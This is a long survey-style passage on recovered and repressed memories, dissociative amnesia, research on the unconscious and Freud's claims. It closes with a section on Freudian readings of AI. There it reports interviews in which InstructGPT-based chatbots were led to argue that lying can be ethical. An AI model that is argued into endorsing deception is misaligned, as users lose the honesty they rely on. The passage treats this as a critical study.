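In the larger of two early surveys, 37 of 40 retractors said they had recovered their memories in therapy, and 33 said the therapist had suggested abuse before they remembered any. Twenty-eight had read *The Courage to Heal*. One study found that retracting a memory took longer than recovering it. Retractors most often said they doubted the memory because of outside evidence, such as a media report about a similar case. After retracting, they believed much less strongly, on average, that the abuse had happened, but their sense of remembering it did not weaken reliably.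 Some were left with what psychologists call a nonbelieved memory, in which a person still seems to remember an event but no longer thinks it happened.

One of the first retractors to speak publicly was Lynn Price Gondolf, who had sought treatment for an eating disorder. She told her therapist that an uncle had repeatedly raped her as a child. The therapist thought her symptoms were too severe for this to explain them fully and suggested that her parents had also abused her. She came to believe this and changed her mind only years later, after entering a drug programme and seeing another therapist. She did not withdraw what she had said about her uncle, so a retraction does not always apply to a whole account.

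Critics point out that a retraction may be mistaken. People who withdraw an accusation can often return to their families, which gives them a strong incentive to retract. In one survey of 20 retractors, most felt they had been under more pressure while recovering the memories than while retracting them, but this too is only their own account. Retractors may also differ from other accusers. In a survey of 1,847 American families who said a relative had falsely accused them, only 8% of the accusers had retracted.

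In 1991 a court sentenced Melvin Quinney to 20 years in prison, largely because his ten-year-old son John testified that his father had abused him. John had first denied the abuse, but changed his account after relatives, friends and psychologists suggested it had happened. He withdrew the claim in 2014 and cleared his father's name in 2023. The case shows how suggestion can produce a false accusation, although John was a child responding to the adults around him, not an adult recovering a memory after years of forgetting.

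### Other reasons for a missing memory

A genuine memory can return after many years without having been repressed. People forget much of their childhood and sometimes remember parts of it when reminded. Dodier, Barzykowski and Souchay (2023), in *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form*, describe a girl of 16 who heard her great-uncle's name in conversation and suddenly remembered that he had sexually abused her when she was eight. They compare this to a cherry reminding someone of picking fruit with their grandparents.

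The psychologist Richard McNally has proposed that many victims were too young to understand what was happening and found it strange or confusing but not terrifying, so they had little reason to keep thinking about it. Years later, a reminder brings it back, and the adult recognises it as abuse. On this account, the distress comes from the new understanding, so it could not have caused the earlier forgetting. In a French survey of 3,346 people, about a third of those who reported recovered memories of abuse said they had never really forgotten the event but had come to see it differently.

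People can also forget that they remembered something. The psychologist Jonathan Schooler studied people who said they had just recovered a memory of abuse, although relatives recalled them talking about it years earlier. Geraerts, Lindsay and colleagues tested whether such mistakes were common in *Cognitive mechanisms underlying recovered memory experiences of childhood sexual abuse*. People who had recovered memories spontaneously were especially likely to forget that they had remembered something earlier in the experiment, but they were not especially prone to false memories. People who had recovered memories in suggestive therapy were especially prone to false memories, but not to forgetting that they had remembered something. This suggests that people can come to say "I had completely forgotten" in at least two ways.

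Trying to remember an event can make people think they had forgotten it. In an experiment by Don Read and Stephen Lindsay, people spent time recalling details of an ordinary childhood event, such as a summer camp. Afterwards they were more likely than a comparison group to say that they had once been unable to remember the event. Therapy often involves a similar effort to remember, so surveys that ask patients whether they ever forgot their abuse may overestimate forgetting.

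Some people remember the abuse but do not want to talk about it. They may feel ashamed, want to protect a relative or expect nobody to believe them. An interviewer cannot distinguish their silence from forgetting.

### Whether it happened and why it was forgotten

Brewin argues that the memory wars mixed up two questions, whether a recovered memory is accurate and what had kept it from awareness. He says that experts have agreed since the 1990s that recovered memories may be genuine, false or a mixture, and that therapists should not use suggestive methods to search for them. In his view, criticism of unconscious repression does not answer the researchers who accept recovered memories, because they mostly do not rely on it. He examined the most influential publications that critics had accused of promoting repression and found none that specifically endorsed the unconscious kind.

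Loftus and McNally put more weight on the harm done by belief in repression. Loftus thinks therapists who hold this belief can lead patients to remember abuse that never happened. McNally called the idea that people repress and later recover traumatic events "the most pernicious bit of folklore ever to infect psychology and psychiatry". Yet his own explanation assumes that some recovered memories are genuine, so he and Brewin disagree less about the accuracy of these memories than his remark suggests. They differ more over how much damage the concept of repression still does. Otgaar and colleagues agree with Loftus and McNally about the damage, citing recent surveys in which many therapists said they believed in repressed memories.

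Corroboration can show that abuse happened, but not that the victim repressed the memory of it. Researchers would also need evidence that the victim took in the event, later could not recall it even when asked, and lost the memory because it was distressing. A 1995 review, *Can memories of childhood sexual abuse be repressed?*, concluded that the clinical evidence was insufficient to show that people can repress such memories.

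Follow-up studies of documented abuse have since come closer to testing repression. Williams (1995) reported that 16% of the women who remembered the recorded abuse said there had been a time when they did not. Goodman's group asked 138 people who had reported their abuse a similar question, and 21 said they had once forgotten it. Most of the 21 said they had been afraid and had not wanted to think about it, which sounds more like deliberate avoidance than an unconscious process. Those who had suffered more severe abuse were more likely to say they had forgotten it, but they also described it more accurately.

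The researchers then asked the 21 whether they would have remembered the abuse if someone had asked them about it during that time. Only five said no. One had been asleep when the assault began, so he may never have taken it in fully. Another had been five or younger, and remembered at seven, when the abuser confessed to his parents. A third said he had forgotten after a suicide attempt and remembered as a teenager, when he saw the accused woman in court. None of the five described being unable to remember the abuse until adulthood, although one gave no details of how the memory returned.

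## Case reports and the dispute over dissociative amnesia

Psychiatrists sometimes see patients who have lost much more than a few childhood memories. *Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* describes a 27-year-old man who woke one morning not knowing who or where he was. He learned his name and profession from an ID card in his wallet. Most of his memories returned after about two days, but he still could not remember the previous four and a half years. His scans and neurological tests were normal. Before losing his memory, he had been very busy at work and worried about his upcoming marriage.

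Psychiatrists call this dissociative amnesia. Much of the evidence for it comes from case reports like this one. Psychologists disagree about whether such reports show that distress can block a memory, or only that doctors have not found another cause.

### The criteria and their relation to repression

Mangiulli, Otgaar and Merckelbach (2021), in *A Critical Review of Case Studies on Dissociative Amnesia*, set out the criteria from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual:

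1. The person cannot recall important information about their own life, usually about something traumatic or stressful, and ordinary forgetting does not account for this.
2. The loss causes significant distress or interferes with work or social life.
3. Neither drugs, alcohol nor a medical condition explains it.
4. No other disorder explains it better, such as dementia, brain injury or post-traumatic stress disorder.

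The amnesia may cover a limited period, parts of a single event or, rarely, the person's whole life.

The criteria do not mention repression. Many clinicians explain the amnesia by dissociation, an idea they take from Freud's French contemporary Pierre Janet. Janet thought that a psychological shock could cause memory loss, as a brain injury can. In Freud's mature theory, people repress wishes that conflict with their standards, whereas dissociation is a reaction to an overwhelming event. The diagnosis also does not require the lost memory to press for expression or return in disguise.

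Critics think dissociative amnesia is largely repression under a new name. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of dissociative amnesia and repressed memory*, call the two "strikingly similar". In both, a person copes with trauma by losing access to the memory, which stays in storage and can later return intact. This is closer to Freud's theory of the 1890s than to his later theory about wishes. Clinicians do not keep the two ideas separate either. Of the case reports that Mangiulli and colleagues reviewed, 53 attributed the amnesia to dissociation and 25 to repression, 19 used the two terms interchangeably, and 31 mentioned neither.

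### A review of 128 cases

Mangiulli and colleagues searched English-language journals from 2000 to 2020 and found 60 articles describing 128 patients. They then checked whether the authors had considered other explanations for the memory loss.

| Other explanation | Patients it could apply to | Patients for whom the authors addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Malingering (faking the amnesia) | 128 | 40 considered, of whom 18 tested |
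| Both brain injury and neurocognitive disorders such as dementia | 128 | 40 |
| Ordinary forgetting | 31 | 2 |
| Never having taken in the event | 31 | 3 |

Ordinary forgetting could explain the memory loss only in the 31 patients who had forgotten particular events or short periods, because people don't ordinarily forget their own names. The case reports on 26 patients did not discuss any of the alternative diagnoses listed in DSM-5.

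Twenty-five cases had a legal side, yet the reports on 16 of them did not mention malingering. One patient was a young woman who could not remember an episode of shoplifting. Offenders often claim amnesia. In a study of 308 patients in forensic institutions, most of whom had committed violent crimes, 23% claimed some amnesia for what they had done. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a 29-year-old man who arrived at his parents' house covered in blood. Police found his girlfriend dead from stab wounds. He told them he could not remember what had happened, but several checks indicated that he was pretending.

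One such check is a memory test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about 25 out of 50 right by guessing. A score of 15 or lower would happen by luck only about three times in a thousand, so it suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. One patient in the review scored below chance on some tests, but the authors wrote that without a confession they could not conclude the patient was faking.

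The supposed causes were also often weak. Authors reported a traumatic or stressful event before the amnesia in 96 cases, and had outside confirmation in 27. The most common event, in 32 cases, was a mild head injury or something similar, which might have caused the amnesia directly. Only 21 patients had a history of severe trauma such as sexual assault or childhood abuse. For other patients, authors cited a disappointing career or an argument with a friend. Most adults have had some such trouble recently, so a doctor who looks for it after the amnesia begins will usually find it.

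Two case reports covered every feature in the manual, but Mangiulli and colleagues found neither convincing. One patient's brain scans could have reflected transient global amnesia, a temporary neurological condition. The other patient became unable to form new memories after failing to repay money to a friend, and nobody tested whether he was faking.

DSM-5 describes the amnesia as always potentially reversible, because the memory is still in storage. The 55 patients who had not recovered their memories cannot count against this claim, because it says only "potentially". Patients who received psychotherapy recovered at least some memories much more often than the others (26 of 29, compared with 26 of 99). But doctors may be more likely to publish their successes, and many of the treated patients had hypnosis, which can produce false memories along with real ones.

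The review has limits too. Mangiulli and colleagues counted a check as missing if the article did not mention it, although some doctors may have done the check and left it out of the article for lack of space. Published cases are also unusual, since about half of these patients had lost their whole life history, which the manual describes as rare. The review therefore gives good reason to distrust the published cases, but not to conclude that the disorder does not exist, and Mangiulli and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

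Researchers have also looked for signs of the amnesia in the brain. The study of the 27-year-old attributes his condition to the front of the brain inhibiting memory, much as Anderson and Green proposed for suppressed words, but it included only two patients. Otgaar and colleagues found no consistent pattern across 33 papers. Nineteen linked the amnesia to the prefrontal cortex, though not to the same parts of it. In most studies that recorded brain activity, either the patients were not trying to recall the missing events or the researchers did not report what the patients were doing.

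### Trauma, fantasy and sleep

People who report more trauma also report more dissociation, a term that covers experiences from absent-mindedness to feeling unreal. Some psychologists think trauma causes dissociation. Others think people who dissociate easily also fantasise vividly and may come to remember trauma that never happened.

*Evaluation of the Evidence for the Trauma and Fantasy Models of Dissociation* (Dalenberg, Brand and colleagues, 2012) compared the two explanations on eight predictions. The link between trauma and dissociation was moderate and consistent, and it held both when researchers used objective measures of trauma and when they took people's tendency to fantasise into account. The result with objective measures is more important, because a patient's fantasies cannot explain abuse that somebody else recorded. Dalenberg and colleagues concluded that trauma causes dissociation.

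Lynn, Lilienfeld and colleagues replied in *The Trauma Model of Dissociation* (2014) that the evidence for most of these predictions was poor and that correlation does not establish cause. They gave more weight to fantasy, suggestibility and everyday lapses of attention. Sceptics such as Lynn also stress poor sleep and what people learn about dissociation from therapists and the media. But the sleep explanation can be compatible with the trauma model, because a child who lives in fear may sleep badly for years, and the lost sleep may then cause some of the dissociation.

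In *Reality versus fantasy*, Dalenberg and colleagues replied that their critics had conceded the main point, that trauma is one cause of dissociation. The remaining disagreement is largely about how important a cause it is. Resolving that disagreement either way would not establish that dissociative amnesia exists, because someone can score high on a dissociation questionnaire without having forgotten any trauma.

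Researchers have tested amnesia more directly in people with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, who often say that one of their identities cannot remember what another has experienced. *The elusive search for a biomarker of dissociative amnesia* (Huntjens, Otgaar and colleagues, 2022) cites about 15 publications in which objective tests showed that information, including information about trauma, did pass between identities. A defender of dissociative amnesia could reply that a memory may affect test answers even if the person cannot consciously recall it. Still, the results show that a sincere report of amnesia is not enough to establish it.

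### The search for cases before 1800

The Harvard psychiatrist Harrison Pope and his colleagues reasoned in *Is dissociative amnesia a culture-bound syndrome?* (Pope, Poliakoff and colleagues, 2006) that if the human brain could naturally block out a traumatic event, writers in every age should have described it, as they described depression and dementia. They offered $1,000 for an example from before 1800. According to *Repressed Memory* (2007), the earliest example to emerge was *Nina*, an opera performed in Paris in 1786. Pope and his colleagues concluded that dissociative amnesia is a product of nineteenth-century culture.

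*Disturbances in memory for trauma are a common phenomenon* (2009) objects that they did not properly explain why they rejected the other entries, and offers further examples from before 1800. *Memory and Self* notes that critics also cite Pliny the Elder, a first-century Roman writer who named fright as a cause of memory loss. But general memory loss caused by a fright is different from forgetting the frightening event itself and remembering it later.

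The lack of early examples is stronger evidence against a common and dramatic disorder than against a rare one. Pope and colleagues argued that complete amnesia for a major trauma would be too striking for people to overlook. That is reasonable for a man who forgets a battle, but a woman who forgot being abused as a child, and never told anyone when she remembered, would have left no record.

### Who still believes in unconscious repression?

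In 2019 Henry Otgaar and colleagues argued that belief in repressed memories remained widespread and might be growing. Across many surveys, 58% of people agreed that such memories exist. Brewin replied that they were fighting an imaginary enemy, because he had found no influential publication that specifically endorsed unconscious repression. His search started from the 93 works cited most often in 188 articles on recovered or repressed memories.

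Brewin also objected to the surveys' wording. Researchers typically asked whether people can repress traumatic experiences for many years and then recover them, without specifying whether the repression was unconscious. When he and his colleagues asked about experiences that people had "deliberately blocked out", just as many respondents agreed. Respondents may have meant only that people avoid painful subjects.

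Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists*, answered both points. One of the works Brewin had inspected contains the phrase "memories that had been entirely repressed", which is weak evidence because it leaves open how the repression happened. Otgaar and colleagues had a better example from outside his list, in which researchers wrote that people repress unconscious conflicts, which continue to affect them and may cause panic attacks or bodily symptoms. So some scholars hold a view close to Freud's, although a few quotations cannot show how many.

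Their survey evidence is stronger. In one study, 81% of the 909 people who agreed that traumatic memories are often repressed said the memories were unconscious. In a French survey, 92% agreed that unconscious repressed memories can cause mental health problems, but only 52% agreed that these are memories of events people do not know happened to them, which is roughly what the phrase means. Many people evidently believe in unconscious repression without a clear idea of what it is, so Brewin's concern about wording was partly justified.

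Radcliffe and Patihis (2025), in *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs*, surveyed 178 British mental health professionals and 419 members of the public. Sixty-two of the professionals practised EMDR, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients think about a painful memory while following a movement with their eyes or attending to taps or tones. The table gives the percentage who agreed at least slightly with each statement:

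| Statement | EMDR therapists | Other trauma therapists | Other professionals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traumatic memories are often repressed | 82 | 92 | 78 | 90 |
| Therapy can accurately retrieve repressed memories | 56 | 75 | 57 | 75 |
| Dissociative amnesia prevents people from recalling trauma | 90 | 96 | 84 | 91 |
| People can develop false memories of abuse or trauma | 66 | 61 | 71 | 64 |

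Some of this agreement was weak. Among the 24 clinical psychologists, 58% agreed that traumatic memories are often repressed, but more than half of those agreed only slightly. 90% of EMDR therapists agreed that dissociative amnesia prevents recall, but only 25% of those who answered a later question said there was strong scientific evidence for it. The professionals had volunteered, mostly after seeing advertisements or emails, and there were only 24 "other trauma therapists", so the figures may not hold for British therapists in general. The question about repression described it as a defence against painful content but again did not describe it as unconscious.

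These beliefs could affect treatment. In one EMDR technique, the therapist asks patients to let their minds float back to an earlier time when something similar happened. A therapist who expects to find a hidden memory may treat whatever scene comes up as one. Radcliffe and Patihis mention that an Italian court convicted an EMDR therapist of unintentionally causing serious psychological injury by encouraging false memories of sexual abuse. Memory experts identified the suggestive techniques from recordings of the sessions.

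### Memories under psilocybin

A new dispute began in 2025, when Peck and colleagues published two case reports of patients who had taken psilocybin, the drug in "magic mushrooms", as a treatment for anorexia. Both patients seemed to remember traumatic events they had forgotten. Peck and colleagues acknowledged that they could not confirm the events, but they still used the phrase "dissociated traumatic memories" in their title.

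Kangaslampi, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin*, accept that the memories may have been accurate but say the reports do not show it. The patients might have reinterpreted an event they already remembered, or forgotten that they had remembered it before. Psychedelic drugs may also make people more suggestible, and often give them a strong sense that a truth has been revealed. Peck and colleagues recommended carefully telling future patients that forgotten material might emerge. Their critics would rather warn patients that a feeling of certainty is not evidence. The warning seems safer, because telling patients to expect forgotten memories may encourage them to find some.

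Kangaslampi and colleagues also call dissociative amnesia unfalsifiable, arguing that researchers cannot test a memory that its owner does not know about. That claim is too strong, because researchers can test for a memory without relying on the person's own report, as they did in the studies of dissociative identity disorder.

### What would make a case convincing

Merckelbach, Merten and Lilienfeld (2011) endorse the view that case studies are useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, but one good case could show that dissociative amnesia exists.

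In such a case, an adult might describe an assault in detail to the police, then years later be unable to recall it even when a researcher tells her what happened. She has no brain disorder and nothing to gain from pretending, and she passes tests for malingering. Eventually she remembers details that match the police record and that nobody has told her since she made the report. Mangiulli and colleagues say future reports may meet a standard of this kind. Until then, they would prefer doctors to write "unexplained memory loss".

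Brewin asks for less, because he thinks corroborated cases have already shown that people can completely forget a trauma and later remember it. He regards the cause of the forgetting as an open question, and even the ideal case would not answer it. To find out whether distress causes the forgetting, researchers would have to follow people who had lived through documented events, some painful and some not, and see whether they forgot the painful ones more often. Goodman's follow-up study could not test this, because it compared only more severe abuse with less severe abuse.

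## Experiments on unconscious processing and what they leave of Freud's unconscious

Even a well-documented case of dissociative amnesia would not show why the person had lost the memory. Much mental processing is unconscious for reasons unrelated to distress. Someone reading a page recognises the words but cannot observe how they do it, however hard they try. Psychologists use the term "cognitive unconscious" for processing that is outside awareness because of how the mind is built, with no motive to hide it.

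Freud's unconscious is dynamic, meaning that a motive keeps the contents of the unconscious out of awareness and that these contents press to return. For example, a young woman forgot a thought she had at her sister's deathbed because, in Freud's view, it revolted her. An experiment on unconscious processing therefore supports his theory only if it shows that people are unaware of something because awareness would be painful.

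### Skills, lost memories and unseen words

In *The Cognitive Unconscious*, published in *Science* in 1987, the psychologist John Kihlstrom argued that unconscious processing is a normal part of perceiving, remembering and acting. He later called repression a will-o'-the-wisp. *The Unconscious* (Kihlstrom, 2018) updates the evidence on unconscious processing.

Some unconscious processing comes from practised skills. In J. R. Stroop's test, people see the word "yellow" in green ink and have to name the ink's colour. They have practised reading for so long that they cannot help reading the word, which interferes with their answer.

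Other evidence comes from patients whose brain damage left them unable to remember recent events. Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz had such patients study a list of words. The patients could not remember studying it, but when they were later given a few letters of a word and had to complete it, they tended to produce words from the list.

People can also respond to things they have not consciously seen. In the early 1980s Anthony Marcel flashed a word such as "doctor" and followed it with a pattern that kept people from seeing it. They were then quicker to recognise a related word, such as "nurse", as a real word. Critics disputed the finding, but according to Kihlstrom the debate is now mostly about how much people can extract from a stimulus they do not see. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald thinks they can grasp only a little of its meaning.

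Hypnosis provides the closest parallel to repression. Some people who learn a list of animals under hypnosis cannot recall it afterwards if the hypnotist has suggested that they will forget it. They are still more likely to name animals from the list when asked to name some animals, and the whole memory comes back at a prearranged signal, so it must have been intact while they could not recall it. But these people forget because a hypnotist suggested it, not because the list distresses them.

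### Westen's defence of Freud

In *The Scientific Legacy of Sigmund Freud* (1998), Drew Westen, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, argued that research now supported several of Freud's claims, above all that people have unconscious feelings and motives and that these can conflict with one another. He disagreed with the many psychologists who accepted the cognitive unconscious but thought it had little to do with Freud.

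Westen did not defend everything Freud taught. In a survey he conducted, 86 clinicians who worked in Freud's tradition agreed more strongly with the claims he defended than with older doctrines such as the Oedipus complex and the theory of two basic drives, sex and aggression.

Westen cited a 1951 experiment as evidence of unconscious feelings. People received mild electric shocks along with certain nonsense syllables, and later the syllables made them sweat even when shown too briefly to recognise. He also described a doctor, Claparède, who hid a pin between his fingers while shaking hands with a patient who had amnesia. When they next met, the patient did not recognise him but refused to shake his hand and could not explain why.

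His evidence for unconscious motives came partly from a test in which people make up stories about pictures. Psychologists score the stories for motives such as the need to achieve. These scores hardly correlate with what people say about their own motives, but they predict long-term success in business better than self-reports do. Self-reports predict effort better than the scores do when someone has just told people that they need to do well.

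Westen also relied on experiments by the social psychologist John Bargh. Participants first did a task containing words about achievement, such as "strive", or about friendship. They then worked on a puzzle with an incompetent partner, whom they would embarrass by doing well. Those who had seen the achievement words did better, and when questioned afterwards, they did not know that the words might have influenced them.

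Westen took an example of conflict from research on racial prejudice. In a 1995 experiment, Russell Fazio and his colleagues showed participants Black and white faces, each followed by a word to classify as good or bad. Some participants were especially quick to classify bad words after Black faces. This measure predicted how friendly a Black assistant found participants, but not the opinions they expressed on racial issues.

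All of these results can be explained without a motive for keeping something out of awareness. Claparède's patient had brain damage, and Bargh's participants had no reason to hide from themselves that they wanted to do well at a puzzle. Fazio's experiment comes closer to Freud's idea of repression, because people who consider themselves unprejudiced do have a reason to hide a prejudice from themselves. But they could have picked up an association from their culture without noticing.

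Westen knew he had to show more than unawareness, so he argued that some mental contents are dynamically unconscious, meaning "kept unconscious for a reason". He relied mainly on studies of people, including repressors, who report calm while their bodies show stress, so his argument shares the weaknesses of that research. But he also offered a plausible mechanism that doesn't require psychic energy. Just as people learn to avoid a hot stove, they may learn to turn their attention away from thoughts that make them ashamed or anxious, and can do so without noticing.

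Westen called the evidence for unconscious emotion incontrovertible, while Kihlstrom, twenty years later, called the evidence that people can be unaware of their own emotions sparse. They differ partly because an unseen syllable can cause unease that the person notices, in which case only the cause is unconscious. Kihlstrom concluded that nothing in the research he reviewed supported Freud's view of the unconscious as a store of repressed sexual and aggressive impulses.

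Epstein (1994) argued that the cognitive unconscious was too bland to explain people who are emotional and in conflict with themselves. The criticism is fair if the cognitive unconscious is supposed to explain everything, but it is not evidence that Freud's unconscious exists.

### Words flashed for a thousandth of a second

Howard Shevrin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, tested material that clinicians believed particular patients had repressed. *Subliminal unconscious conflict alpha power inhibits supraliminal conscious symptom experience* (Shevrin, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2013) describes his experiments with people who had social phobia, an intense fear of social situations. Clinicians interviewed each person at length and inferred an unconscious conflict, such as one about a father. They then chose words connected with the conflict, words describing the person's symptoms,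 and other unpleasant words for comparison.

In the first experiment, 11 people saw the words for either 1 millisecond, too briefly to detect, or 30 milliseconds. Recordings of their brain activity distinguished the conflict words from the other unpleasant words better at the shorter exposure. For symptom words, the longer exposure worked better. When the participants sorted the words, they did not group the conflict words together. Shevrin took this to mean the connection between them was unconscious.

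The second experiment was meant to show that the conflict affected the symptoms. Ten people saw pairs of words one second apart. The first word appeared for 1 or 30 milliseconds, and the second was always visible. The researchers measured alpha waves, brain activity at 8 to 13 cycles a second, which they took as a sign that the brain was inhibiting something.

People who had more alpha activity after hidden conflict words also had more after the symptom words that followed. The correlation was 0.68, controlling for alpha activity following hidden symptom words (p = 0.043). It was 0.29 when the second word was merely unpleasant and 0.27 when the conflict words were visible, and neither differed reliably from zero. Shevrin and colleagues concluded that they had found evidence of repression in the brain.

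This is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. With ten people, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to above 0.9, and the gap between 0.68 and 0.29 could easily be due to chance. Hidden conflict words did not raise alpha activity on average. The researchers tested eight correlations, and the only other significant one, which they had not predicted, was a correlation of 0.70 between visible symptom words and alpha activity after the unpleasant comparison words. Shevrin and colleagues suggested that this might be a false positive, but the correlation they had predicted was no stronger.

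The design also had problems. All the hidden words came before all the visible ones, so tiredness or growing familiarity could explain differences between the two conditions. The researchers did not adjust for each person's resting level of alpha activity, although someone with high alpha at one moment will probably still have high alpha a second later. They also could not match the words for emotional arousal.

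Even a much larger experiment of this kind would leave the main question open. The words came from interviews, so the patients had not lost access to them, but a clinician inferred the conflict that supposedly connected them. Researchers could test that inference by showing each patient words chosen for another patient's conflict and checking whether the effect disappeared.

Adolf Grünbaum, one of Freud's best-known critics, had accepted Shevrin's first experiment as evidence of unconscious conflict but said it did not show that conflict causes symptoms. PsyPost's *Freud's theory of unconscious conflict linked to anxiety symptoms* (2012), a press release from Shevrin's university, reports that Grünbaum answered news of the second experiment with an email saying "I am satisfied". His approval does not make up for the small sample, and Shevrin and colleagues wrote that their conclusions needed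 replication with more people, which they planned to carry out.

### Doubts about unconscious influence

Since Westen wrote, researchers have failed to replicate some of Bargh's best-known results. In a 1996 experiment, Bargh and his colleagues had students rearrange sentences containing words associated with old age, and reported that the students then walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels in 2012, timing the students with infrared sensors, and found no effect. In a second experiment, students did walk more slowly, but only when the experimenters expected them to.

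In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues tried twice to repeat a result closer to Westen's argument, that words about achievement improve performance on a puzzle, and failed both times. But a 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues found that priming with words changed behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation on average. That figure may be too high if failed studies went unpublished.

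These failures affect some kinds of priming more than others. Psychologists have repeatedly found that reading "doctor" speeds up recognition of "nurse", at least when people can see both words. They have much more reason to doubt that a few words can activate a motive and change what someone does next, which is the effect Westen's argument depended on.

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks raised the broader objection that researchers often conclude people are unaware of an influence because the researchers asked about it badly. A good test of awareness must cover the information that actually guided the choice, be given soon after the choice, and be able to detect partial knowledge. Newell and Shanks found that evidence for unconscious influences on decisions mostly disappeared when researchers met these standards.

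In one gambling game, players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Early research suggested that players began to avoid the bad decks before they knew which ones were bad. When other researchers questioned players more often and in more detail, most players could say which decks were better by the time they were choosing well.

The same objection applies to Bargh's puzzle experiment, because the researchers questioned participants only at the end. Shevrin and colleagues describe no test of whether their ten participants could detect the hidden words, and rely on earlier work showing that people cannot do so at that exposure. The objection matters less for amnesia, because patients have trouble remembering even when asked directly and immediately.

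### Repression in neuropsychoanalysis

Researchers in neuropsychoanalysis have changed Freud's concept of repression in response to such findings. Shevrin and colleagues now describe it as a series of unconscious decisions that use the brain's ordinary means of inhibition, rather than as a force.

In *The Scientific Standing of Psychoanalysis* (2018) and related work, Mark Solms argues that feelings are always conscious and that the repressed consists of predictions about how to meet emotional needs. Children learn many such predictions, and the successful ones become automatic, like riding a bicycle. Solms thinks repression is making a poor solution automatic too early, which children do when they face a problem that no available action can solve.

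Suppose a child's parents ignore him whenever he asks for comfort, and he learns to keep quiet. As an adult, he still keeps quiet when he is upset because he unconsciously predicts that silence is the best he can do. His need for comfort remains unmet, so he keeps feeling lonely. In Solms's version of the return of the repressed, this feeling returns while the prediction behind it stays unconscious.

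Solms's account makes repression much more like the cognitive unconscious, because the repressed prediction works like a skill and the person cannot recall it as an event. As in other feedback models of drives, the pressure comes from an unmet need and would exist without repression. Solms would also have to show how a repressed prediction differs from an ordinary bad habit. Brain research supports some of his assumptions, such as the existence of automatic memories that people cannot put into words, but that evidence does not test whether children acquire these memories in the way he describes.

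### The five claims

Freud's second claim, that excluded material persists, has the most support. Research on amnesia and hypnosis shows that memories can affect behaviour even when a person cannot recall them. A repressed wish could therefore persist too, but this research does not show that one stays intact for decades. Westen also cites men whom behaviour therapists in the 1970s believed they had "cured" of homosexuality. The men no longer reported any response to pictures of naked men, but physical measurements showed that the pictures still aroused them. Their attraction had evidently persisted, though the men may have known about it and told the therapists what the therapists wanted to hear.

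The evidence for the first claim, that the exclusion has a motive, is suggestive at best. *Seven Pillars of Defense Mechanism Theory* (Cramer, 2009) describes an experiment in which children tried to roll a marble fast enough to get their names on an honour board. Those who heard they had failed then told stories with more signs of denial and projection. This fits the idea that distress sets off defences. But an unexplained angry character counted as projection, and a child who has just lost a game may invent one simply because they are angry.

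The best evidence for the third claim, constant pressure, is a 1990 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues. They told some people to suppress an exciting thought about sex and others to think about it. Both groups were equally aroused, but those who had suppressed the thought became aroused again when it returned, while the others had got used to it. Westen thought this supported Freud, but the people in the experiment knew what they were suppressing, so it does not show that a thought builds up pressure while it is unconscious. In one of Bargh's experiments, the influence of the achievement words wore off after a few trials.

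These experiments give almost no support to the fourth claim, that the repressed returns in disguise. Shevrin's come closest, but clinicians decided how each symptom resembled a conflict, and nobody tested whether they were right.

These experiments did not test the fifth claim, that making the material conscious removes the symptom. In Cramer's study of 120 children aged about seven or ten, those who better understood a defence tended to use it less. But the children were explaining the behaviour of a child in a story, and none had recovered a repressed wish or lost a symptom. Shevrin and colleagues proposed testing the claim more directly by showing patients the same conflict words again after successful treatment, to see whether the effect on alpha activity had gone.

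## Freud and Jung in writing about AI and in assessments of chatbots

Experiments on people give more support to Freud's claim that excluded material persists than to his claims that it presses for expression and returns in disguise. Some writers on AI apply all three claims to language models, while others borrow only his vocabulary to describe what training does to a model.

### Freud's map of the mind

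About a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) proposed a Freudian reading of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. In *Structured Like a Language Model*, they compared the pretrained model to the id, Freud's name for the unconscious source of a person's impulses, because the model links together everything it has learned from the internet. They compared the later training to the superego, the part of the mind that enforces moral rules. They wrote that the training data contain the competing desires of many people, which must then be "regulated and repressed".

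Researchers built three chatbots on InstructGPT and interviewed them. Ali, which was instructed to be truthful, at first said that no situation could justify deception. After a series of hypothetical questions, it agreed that making a chatbot lie could be ethical, and gave a reason nobody had suggested, that the greater good would justify the means. Maria, which was instructed to avoid harm, chose truth over avoiding harm after the interviewer told it a made-up story about friends who kept secrets.

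The interviews show that OpenAI's training had not removed the model's ability to argue for lying, but they are not evidence of any pressure to lie, because Ali changed its position only when an interviewer led it there. Magee and colleagues noticed that even beginning a question with "and" seemed to make the chatbots more likely to agree. They also described their approach as a deliberate fiction and wrote that such a system has no desire, so "repression" in their account mostly means that training made some answers less likely.

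*The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) moves further from Freud. Luca Possati had earlier used the phrase mainly for the human unconscious that people project onto machines. The 2026 paper uses it for something that the architecture of language models produces, and denies that desire, repression or the return of the repressed operates there. This is closer to the cognitive unconscious than to Freud's, since no motive keeps anything hidden.

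### Jung's shadow and the Bing chatbot

Carl Jung, who broke with Freud in 1913, gave the name "shadow" to the traits that people refuse to recognise as their own. These often include cruelty or envy, but Jung thought the shadow could also contain good qualities that a person had never developed. He wanted patients to acknowledge their shadow and make it part of their conscious personality. In the 1930s he wrote that the shadow becomes blacker and denser the less it is part of a person's conscious life.

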